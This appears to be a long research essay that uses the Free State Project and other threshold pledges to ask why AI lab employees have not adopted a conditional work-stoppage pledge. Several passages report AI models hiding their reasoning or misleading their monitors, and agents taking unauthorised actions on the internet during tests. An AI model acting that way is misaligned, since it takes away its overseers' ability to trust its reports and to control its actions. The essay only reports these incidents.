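Jason Sorens, a 24-year-old doctoral student at Yale, proposed the project in July 2001. Libertarians, who want much less government, did badly in elections across the United States, and he thought they would do better if they lived in one place. *When it began, 'I had no idea what it would look like'* (Kitch, 2021) reports his calculation that 20,000 of them would be enough to take over the government of a state with fewer than a million people. From September 2001 he collected signatures on a Statement of Intent, in which each signer declared a "solemn intent" to move within five years of the 20,000th signature.

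The first people to sign the Free State Project's pledge didn't know which state they would move to. *The Early Years of the Free State Project*, by Sorens, describes how they chose New Hampshire from ten states once 5,000 people had signed, in the summer of 2003. Voters had to post a notarised ballot with photo identification at their own expense, and just over 2,500 did. About half the signers didn't vote on where they would live, an early sign that many weren't serious.

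The Free State Project set a deadline of September 2006 for finding all 20,000 people, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Libertarian group eyes state takeover* (2003). By July 2009 it had 9,400 participants, as Geller (2009) reported in *Libertarians seek a place in the New Hampshire sun*. The project's *Our History* dates the trigger to 3 February 2016, more than nine years after the deadline. Signers therefore had until February 2021 to move.

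### How many of them moved

When the Free State Project announced its 20,000th signature, it said that almost 2,000 people had already moved. Its list of early movers had 1,909 names. About 10% of signers had moved before the pledge required them to.

Larger numbers from the same period include people who never moved. The project's sign-up page once listed more than 4,900 participants "already in New Hampshire", and Kitch reports 5,223 arrivals in 2016. But Sorens said that year that the state had about 5,000 liberty activists, roughly 2,000 migrants and 3,000 residents. The Dartmouth's *Free State Project reaches goal* (2016) likewise counted 2,500 local "friends" of the project separately from the 2,000 movers. Most of the 5,223 "arrivals" had probably lived there all along.

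The trigger doesn't seem to have caused a surge in moves. In September 2017, 19 months later, Sorens told the news site InsideSources that 2,000 people had moved, the same round number as before. He didn't expect every signer to move, and said the project was spending money to contact the people on its list.

By May 2022, after the five years had ended, the project's website listed about 6,232 movers. If all of them were signers who had really moved, 31% of signers followed through. But if the count still included existing residents, as the 2016 count apparently did, the useful figure is the increase of about 1,000 since then. Adding those 1,000 to the 2,000 early movers gives 3,000 people, or 15%. I think the rate was probably closer to 15% than 31%, but the published figures can't confirm this.

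In 2026 the project estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 people had moved as participants over 25 years, according to the Concord Monitor. Those figures are 30% to 50% of 20,000, but they aren't a follow-through rate, because the estimate isn't limited to people who signed before the trigger or to those who moved by 2021. One participant the newspaper interviewed had arrived from New Jersey only the previous summer. Kitch wrote in 2021 that there was "no precise tally". It is also unclear whether any of the counts exclude people who later left New Hampshire.

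If the 15% estimate is right, two-thirds of the Free State Project's movers moved before the trigger, when the pledge didn't yet require anything of them. They didn't need the assurance that others would come. Of the 18,000 signers who were waiting for the threshold, only about 1,000 (6%) moved after it was met. With the higher estimate, it would be about 4,200 (24%).

### The first thousand

The project also tried a smaller pledge with a fixed date. Reason's *Free State Update* describes an almost year-long campaign to find 1,000 people who would move within two years, whether or not the project reached 20,000. About 7,500 people had signed the main pledge by then. The deadline was the end of 2008, according to the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper.

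This "First 1000" pledge ran on PledgeBank, a website for such promises. One of the site's staff predicted the result in mySociety's *Which are yours?* (2007): "OK loads won't move. But hundreds will." According to the project's own history, more than 400 people moved, or just over 40%.

That figure is plausible but hard to check. Seven months after the deadline, Geller reported that about 450 people in total had moved with the project. If all of them had signed the First 1000 pledge, the follow-through would be 45%. The Sun Journal reported that more than 100 people had already moved when the pledge reached 1,000. If none of those early movers had signed it, at most 350 of the 450 had, and the follow-through would be at most 35%.

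The smaller pledge had a higher follow-through rate than the main one, and its signers had only two years to change their minds. But they were also unusually eager, since they had volunteered to go early when thousands of other participants hadn't. The result therefore doesn't show that a two-year deadline would have brought 40% of all 20,000 signers.

### Why most signers stayed at home

Somebody who signed in September 2001 at the age of 25 was 39 when the pledge came due. By then she might have had a mortgage, children at school and a husband who hadn't pledged to move. Sorens told Geller that some signers left after the attacks of 11 September because they didn't want to join a secession movement, although he had already dropped the idea of seceding. Econlib's *Congratulations* (2016), an otherwise admiring post, pointed out that restrictive zoning had made New Hampshire less attractive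 by pushing up house prices.

Delay can't be the whole explanation, though. More than half of the 20,000 signed after July 2009, and the project's president, Carla Gericke, said that a significant number signed in the last few months before the trigger, after the project began using social media targeting tools. If delay had been the main problem, many of these late signers, who had hardly waited, should have moved soon after February 2016. Sorens's figure for September 2017 shows no sign that they did, but they had five years to move, so some may have been slow.

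Signing also required little of supporters. They could join online in a few minutes and, according to the Sun Journal, could later withdraw. Reason's *Halfway to Freedom in New Hampshire* joked that "all that is at stake is your ol' sacred honor." Someone who liked the idea but had no plans to move had good reason to sign, because her name brought the total closer to 20,000 and she could decide later. The First 1000 pledge also required little of its signers, and more than half of them also failed to move. The ease of signing is therefore at least as good an explanation as delay, though the two are hard to separate because people also tend to forget pledges that were easy to make.

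Unlike a walkout, the Free State Project could also survive a low turnout, because each new arrival helped a little. By 2017 it had about 20 participants in the state legislature, according to Sorens, although only a tenth of the planned 20,000 had come. A lab strike that needs 300 people and gets 30 achieves nothing, and the 30 may lose their jobs. Lab employees who expect Free State levels of follow-through therefore have much more reason to hesitate than a libertarian who would be happy living in New Hampshire anyway.

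### PledgeBank, crowdfunding and the popular vote

The British charity mySociety ran PledgeBank from 2005 to 2015. Its users promised to do something if enough others joined in, according to SocietyWorks (2024), the charity's commercial arm. Its successes included a pledge by 1,000 people that was meant to create a library in India. In mySociety's *Truth lies within a little and certain compass, but error is immense*, a developer mentions adding emails to ask signers whether they had kept their promises. mySociety doesn't seem to have published the answers, which would have been an excellent source of data on smaller promises.

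One of PledgeBank's builders still judged it a failure. *Part 1* (2012) of his two-part retrospective compares it with Kickstarter, which had attracted a million backers, and the discount site Groupon. The first reason *Part 2* (2012) gives for the failure is that the team gave up, moving on to other work after about two years of experiments. Collective action sites seem to shut down often. According to SocietyWorks, a later talk on the "Civic Tech Graveyard", a collection of discontinued projects, presented collective action as the largest category and PledgeBank as the first example.

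Kickstarter avoids most of PledgeBank's follow-through problem by charging backers' cards automatically when a project reaches its target, but creators still have to deliver what they promised. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 47,000 Kickstarter backers in 2015 and estimated that 9% of funded projects never delivered their rewards. Lab employees could similarly set up a strike fund that collects donations automatically when a threshold is met, though signers would then depend on its managers to pay them. Deposits, discussed earlier, would make collecting a penalty similarly automatic, but signers would still have to stop work themselves.

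The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact uses law instead of money. A US presidential candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win, and most states give all of theirs to the candidate who wins the state. States that join the compact agree to give theirs to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the members together hold at least 270. Virginia's governor signed the state's bill in April 2026, bringing the total to 222, which is 48 short (Lopez, 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners become president*).

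The compact has never taken effect, so it is unknown whether its member states would follow through. Following through would be hard when a state's voters chose one candidate and the compact required its electors to vote for the other. The compact's drafters anticipated that a state might try to leave at that point, so a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term doesn't take effect until after the next president has been chosen. The LessWrong pledge of May 2026 has no such cut-off but could easily add one. The pledge would still lack the force of state law, and even the compact would probably be challenged in court the first time it changed who became president.

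### A march that needs 100,000 people

One threshold pledge about AI is already collecting signatures, though from the general public rather than AI lab employees. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades, asks people to promise to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website for two MIRI leaders' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that a small march can send the wrong message. It promises signers at least a month's notice, except in an emergency.

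At the end of May 2026, the page showed 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target. Another 1,896 people had asked only to be notified. MIRI was still inviting people to pledge in late August. The page gives no closing date and says reaching the target might take months or years.

The count may also include duplicates. One commenter on *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, a LessWrong post about the plan, said they may have been both the first and second person to sign, because they entered the same name and email twice. Another thought the organisers were losing support by tying the pledge to the book's claim that everyone would die, because many people oppose building superintelligence for less drastic reasons.

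MIRI tells supporters that the condition means they "can be sure" their presence will count, but that is true only if the others turn up. If 100,000 people pledged and followed through at the rate of the First 1000, about 40,000 would march. At the Free State Project's lowest rate, 10,000 would. The real share could be higher than either, because marching for a day is much easier than moving house. But if the pledge takes a decade to fill, many of the early signers will have forgotten it.

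### How many signatures make 500 participants?

A planner can calculate how many signatures she needs by dividing the number of participants needed by the expected follow-through rate. The table shows the results for 500 participants.

| Basis for the estimate | Follow-through | Pledges needed for 500 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Free State Project, early movers only | 10% | 5,000 |
| Free State Project, early movers plus the later rise in the count | 15% | About 3,300 |
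| Free State Project, everyone in the 2022 count | 31% | About 1,600 |
| First 1000 | 40% | 1,250 |

Even the last row requires more people than the 1,134 who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by 28 July. If all of them had pledged to stop work, follow-through of 10% to 31% would have produced 113 to 352 strikers across all labs combined. At a lab with 1,000 employees, a planner who expects 31% follow-through can't get 500 strikers even if everybody signs.

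These rates may be too low for lab employees, who can keep their pledge without moving house and will see their colleagues the next day if they break it. On the other hand, lab employees might be threatened with firing, which the Free State Project's signers were not. A planner should treat the range as a first guess and replace it with her own data as soon as she can, for example from a one-day stoppage. Until then, she should plan for the whole range. If she collects 1,250 signatures expecting 40% of signers to follow through, and only 10% do, 125 people will stop work instead of 500.

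She can also give older signatures less weight. Suppose 1,500 people have signed, and 600 of them have confirmed within the past month that they still mean it. If she expects 40% of those 600 and 10% of the other 900 to participate, she should count on 240 plus 90, or 330 in total, which is 170 short of the 500 she needs. She could look for 425 new signers at the 40% rate, or persuade some of the 900 who haven't confirmed to do so, which would add 0.3 to the expected total for each person. Persuading 567 of them would be enough if they were as reliable as the people who confirmed without persuasion, but they probably aren't.

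## Why has no conditional pledge been widely adopted at AI labs?

As far as the public record shows, AI lab employees had no conditional pledge to sign in early December 2026. Nobody appears to have run the survey or built the website proposed in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, or chosen values for N and K. Nobody seems to have funded the $500 contract either. MIRI is collecting pledges towards a threshold for its march, but from the general public.

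The nearest thing to a live walkout, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, was also aimed at the public. It invited people to walk out on Tuesday 20 October, and its partners included National Nurses United and the Women's March. The page gives a date but no threshold, so people who signed up had no assurance that anyone else would come.

A secret pledge could still exist within a small team, but a widely adopted one would probably have leaked. If each signer had an independent 1% chance of mentioning it to a reporter, the chance that all of them kept quiet would be 82% with 20 signers and only 5% with 300. Reporters have spoken to dozens of people in and around the labs since September and have described letters, group chats and a coalition, but no pledge.

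### How many employees would pay for a slowdown?

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources told her that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading version of it.

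Her sources disagreed about what to do. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. People also debated whether to keep future models inside the labs. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Axios also reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei rejected the idea and disputed the reporting. If some employees hold that view, they have little reason to strike against building such systems.

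It would be hard to write one pledge that suits all these people. Someone who thinks the problem is fixable might promise to stop work if the lab releases a model before fixing it, but a colleague who wants all training to end would find that promise far too weak.

Mills doesn't say how many employees are on each side, and people who discuss internal debates with a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. The 2023 AI Impacts survey doesn't settle this either, because it asked researchers about their fears but not about what they would give up. Nobody appears to have published a survey that asks lab staff what they would give up.

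A lab could have many worried employees and still have too few who would sign a pledge. In an invented example, 500 of a lab's 1,000 employees are seriously worried. Half of those want their lab to slow down now, half of that group think a work stoppage would help, and a third of those who think so would risk their jobs for it. That leaves about 42 potential signers, too few to meet a threshold of 50.

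The July letter is consistent with this. Only about 4% of staff at the three largest labs signed it, even though its wording was mild enough that people who thought it was too soon to slow down could sign. OpenAI, in a statement of support quoted in Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, said only that the world would need to pace AI if development accelerated enough "at some point in the future".

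Some employees have been willing to give up their jobs without 300 colleagues leaving too. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes two resignations in one week of February, by Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who had deep reservations about the company's advertising plans. David Robinson, who was in charge of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's releases, left after Coxon did.

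But they had different complaints. According to Dnews' *Παραιτήθηκε επικεφαλής ασφαλείας της OpenAI*, a Greek report, Robinson wrote that people should look deeper than specific rules, at the companies' culture. A complaint about a broken culture would be hard to turn into a red line that signers could agree the lab had crossed.

### Nobody has opened a pledge

Nobody has opened a conditional pledge for AI lab employees. The May 2026 proposal had no one to lead it, and Spartacus, the most suitable platform, was short of money. If the only obstacle were that few employees would sign, we would expect at least one pledge to have opened and stalled, as MIRI's has.

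Yet lab employees have quickly found organisers for other purposes. Reuters reported that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the July letter. Almost a thousand people from two rival companies signed the February letter, according to TechRadar. Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, collected about 250 signatures for an internal petition in a day or two with help from a few friends. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he says he noted which colleagues had put a heart on his messages about military AI, then approached them privately.

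A letter is easier to run than a pledge. The letter's organisers may also have considered a pledge and decided it would fail, since anyone who expects few people to sign has a good reason not to start one. This makes it hard to distinguish a shortage of organisers from a shortage of willing employees. An anonymous survey or an actual pledge would help to tell them apart.

Employees have ways to circulate a conditional pledge. The Irish Times reported in September that some AI workers joked about having lost count of the open letters they had signed and the private AI safety group chats they were in. But many of them may never have received one.

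### Influence from inside

The employees whose signatures matter most may think they don't need a pledge. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives and shape policy at OpenAI and other labs. Any deal the companies make with the government or with one another will also have to satisfy their top scientists. A researcher with that much influence can object privately right away instead of waiting for 299 other people to sign a pledge.

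Before he left, Turner similarly thought Google wouldn't care if 100 random research engineers quit, but might listen if ten people who were hard to replace were ready to quit. His petition asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to do everything he could to stop a military deal that crossed the signers' red lines. Dean publicly backed Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, but Turner doesn't think he used his leverage against Google's own deal, which went ahead. Turner writes that "nearly all" of the senior people he asked to act over several months declined.

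Turner's account is one-sided, and he warns readers that they can't verify what he says about private conversations. It is still a counterexample to the idea that inside influence works, but it doesn't show that employees have stopped believing in inside influence, since Turner kept trying for months.

Fortune describes another reason to stay at a lab, the theory that one's own lab has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely because no rival will act as responsibly. A pledge that takes effect only once enough employees at every lab have signed is meant to address this, but an employee who thinks people at rival labs are irresponsible may not trust them to keep a promise either.

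### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, says he heard a similar reason. Wang says she accidentally opened a confidential message in an executive's mailbox, which she could access for recruitment work, and reported it herself.

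OpenAI denies that it fired the three safety researchers for raising concerns. It says all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a "breach of trust".

Whoever is right, the dismissals make organising look dangerous. Someone running a pledge across several labs would have to talk regularly to people outside her company, and Balesni believes he lost his job for doing so. According to Interia's Polish report *Wielki spór w OpenAI*, he also says some former colleagues are afraid to speak up and wonder whether anyone is monitoring their private messages. He is a party to the dispute, but even a rumour of monitoring could discourage an organiser.

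The October dismissals can't explain why nobody opened a pledge in the previous three years, though earlier cases may have had a similar effect. Employees also kept taking some risks after the dismissals. Mills found her sources then, and DeepMind's union supporters were still campaigning in December. Fear of retaliation seems to deter people from giving their names more than from speaking, which is a serious problem for a pledge that eventually publishes its signatories' names.

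A strike for public safety may fall outside labour-law protection. Whether this deters employees from pledging is harder to assess, because few have said publicly that it does.

### Money and rivals

The risk of losing stock or a visa explains why few employees would promise to resign. It explains much less well why nobody has started a conditional pledge to do something less risky, such as publishing a statement or refusing a single project. Hundreds of people signed the February letter even without a threshold to protect them.

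Anthropic's stock market listing offers a partial test of whether money has deterred staff from pledging. Mills mentions that the company had gone public by late November. If its staff face the usual ban of up to six months on selling shares, they should be free to sell by late May 2027. If interest in a pledge then rises much more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, which was still unlisted in the autumn, money was probably an important obstacle, whereas if nothing changes, it mattered less.

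A pledge is supposed to remove doubt about whether others would act, so that doubt is an odd reason not to have one. The doubt could still be self-fulfilling if everyone expects nobody to sign. It is most reasonable about labs that almost certainly won't take part, such as those in China. But a pledge about one safeguard at one lab wouldn't need anyone in China to sign, and nobody has started such a pledge.

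### When executives want to slow down too

Executives now say much of what pledge organisers would want them to say. In July, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). In September, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly.

The companies have also paused or delayed some training themselves. After OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic temporarily halted some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. It did so because agents in test environments had taken unauthorised actions on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized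 actions* that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its staff followed its safety guardrails. OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models in September. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January.

All this could reduce demand for a pledge, since an employee who wants a pause can reasonably wait to see what her company does. But nobody had opened a pledge before the pauses either. The pauses also didn't reassure everyone. In late November, multiple employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were, and staff who knew about the unreleased models feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

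The same announcements could make a pledge easier to join. A manager would look foolish punishing someone for asking the company to do what its chief executive has just promised. Public promises also provide ready-made red lines. Lotz reports that after training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models. Employees could turn this into a pledge:

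"If at least 100 of us have signed, and Anthropic uses such a model for that research within 14 days of finishing its training, we will refuse to work on the research for two months."

This pledge involves one employer and a date that research staff could check. If Anthropic keeps its word, signers never have to act. The pledge's main weakness is that Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. Amodei also called the waiting period experimental, so the pledge should say what happens if he ends it.

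The pauses also weaken the argument, reported by Axios in July, that no lab can slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work without a binding agreement. But both acknowledged the competitive disadvantages, and these partial delays don't show what either would do if a rival overtook it.

### Colleagues who oppose a pause

A pause could make other employees angry enough to leave for a rival. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that the researchers who advance capabilities often have high status and long-standing connections, so they can rally the rest of the staff. It suggests a sudden pause could cause a backlash as large as the one over Altman's dismissal. A lab that expects this has a reason never to pause, and if it pauses anyway, it may lose its best people to a lab that hasn't.

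Most replies to the post are about planning. One commenter recommended paying staff in money that keeps its value during a pause instead of in shares that would fall. Another suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project they would join if capabilities work stopped. A third pointed out that software companies often move people between very different teams, and that those who maintain servers or clean data could keep doing much the same work.

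The 2026 pauses were a weak test of the argument because they were partial and the companies expected to resume. Coxon and Robinson, who resigned around that time, complained of too little caution. But executives deciding whether to give in to 300 strikers would still have to consider the other 700 employees. If 150 of those 700 threatened to join a rival, the lab could lose them permanently, whereas most of the strikers would come back after two months. A pledge that also stopped work at the rival would make moving there less attractive.

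This argument explains why labs resist pauses better than it explains why employees don't sign pledges. It might indirectly discourage employees from signing if they expect management to side with the colleagues who want to continue.

### Is the window closing?

Alexander urged employees to organise soon, because AI systems that improve themselves could start making researchers obsolete as early as 2027. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers would have to stop work today to hold up a project. If AI agents could do a quarter of each striker's work, 400 would have to stop. If they could do half, 600 would. Above 70%, even a strike by all 1,000 wouldn't be enough.

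A commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argued that automated research lets a lab replace talent with computing power, so a reckless lab could eventually make progress without hiring the people who had paused work at other labs.

The calculation assumes that AI can replace everyone's work equally well. If agents take over routine experiments first, the people who check the results may become harder to replace, and stopping a project might take 30 of them instead of the 300 people it takes now. This leverage would last only as long as the lab insisted on human checks. If models hide their reasoning, as Mills's sources say, a careful lab would need those checks for longer, but a careless one could skip them.

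Labs could also keep the window open by limiting how they use AI in research. Anthropic's 14-day wait does this to a small extent.

Employees who expect to lose their leverage soon have a reason to hurry, so that expectation can't explain why nobody launched a pledge in 2024 or 2025. It does count against pledges that might take years to get enough signatures, because a worried employee who expects to lose her leverage within a year may prefer to resign or sign a letter now.

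### Ranking the explanations

Employees can't adopt a pledge that nobody has offered them, and this explanation has the most direct evidence. The second explanation is that too few people are willing to make sacrifices for a slowdown. That would explain why organisers haven't offered a pledge, but the evidence for it is indirect. The hope of influencing a lab from inside ranks third because it appeals most to the researchers with the most leverage.

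Retaliation ranks fourth because the best evidence for it dates only from October. Personal sacrifice and doubt about rivals are strong objections to the most demanding pledges, but they don't explain the absence of modest ones.

| Rank | Explanation | Strength of evidence | If it is right, adoption should rise when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No trusted organiser has opened a pledge | Strong that none is open, weaker on why | A group that employees already trust opens one with a stated threshold and an audited platform |
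| 2 | Too few employees would bear a cost for a slowdown | Fairly strong but indirect | A serious incident changes minds, or a pledge asks for one specific safeguard |
| 3 | Influential staff prefer to work from inside | Moderate | Executives openly break a promise that those staff had secured |
| 4 | Staff fear retaliation or legal trouble | Moderate since October 2026, weaker before | Dismissed organisers win their cases, or labs agree to protect staff who refuse work |
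| 5 | The personal cost is too high | Strong for resignation, weak for cheaper actions | Staff can sell their shares, or a fund covers lost pay |
| 6 | People doubt that others or rival labs would act | Strong for a seven-lab pledge, weak for one lab | Staff at xAI and the Chinese labs sign too, or organisers start with a single lab |
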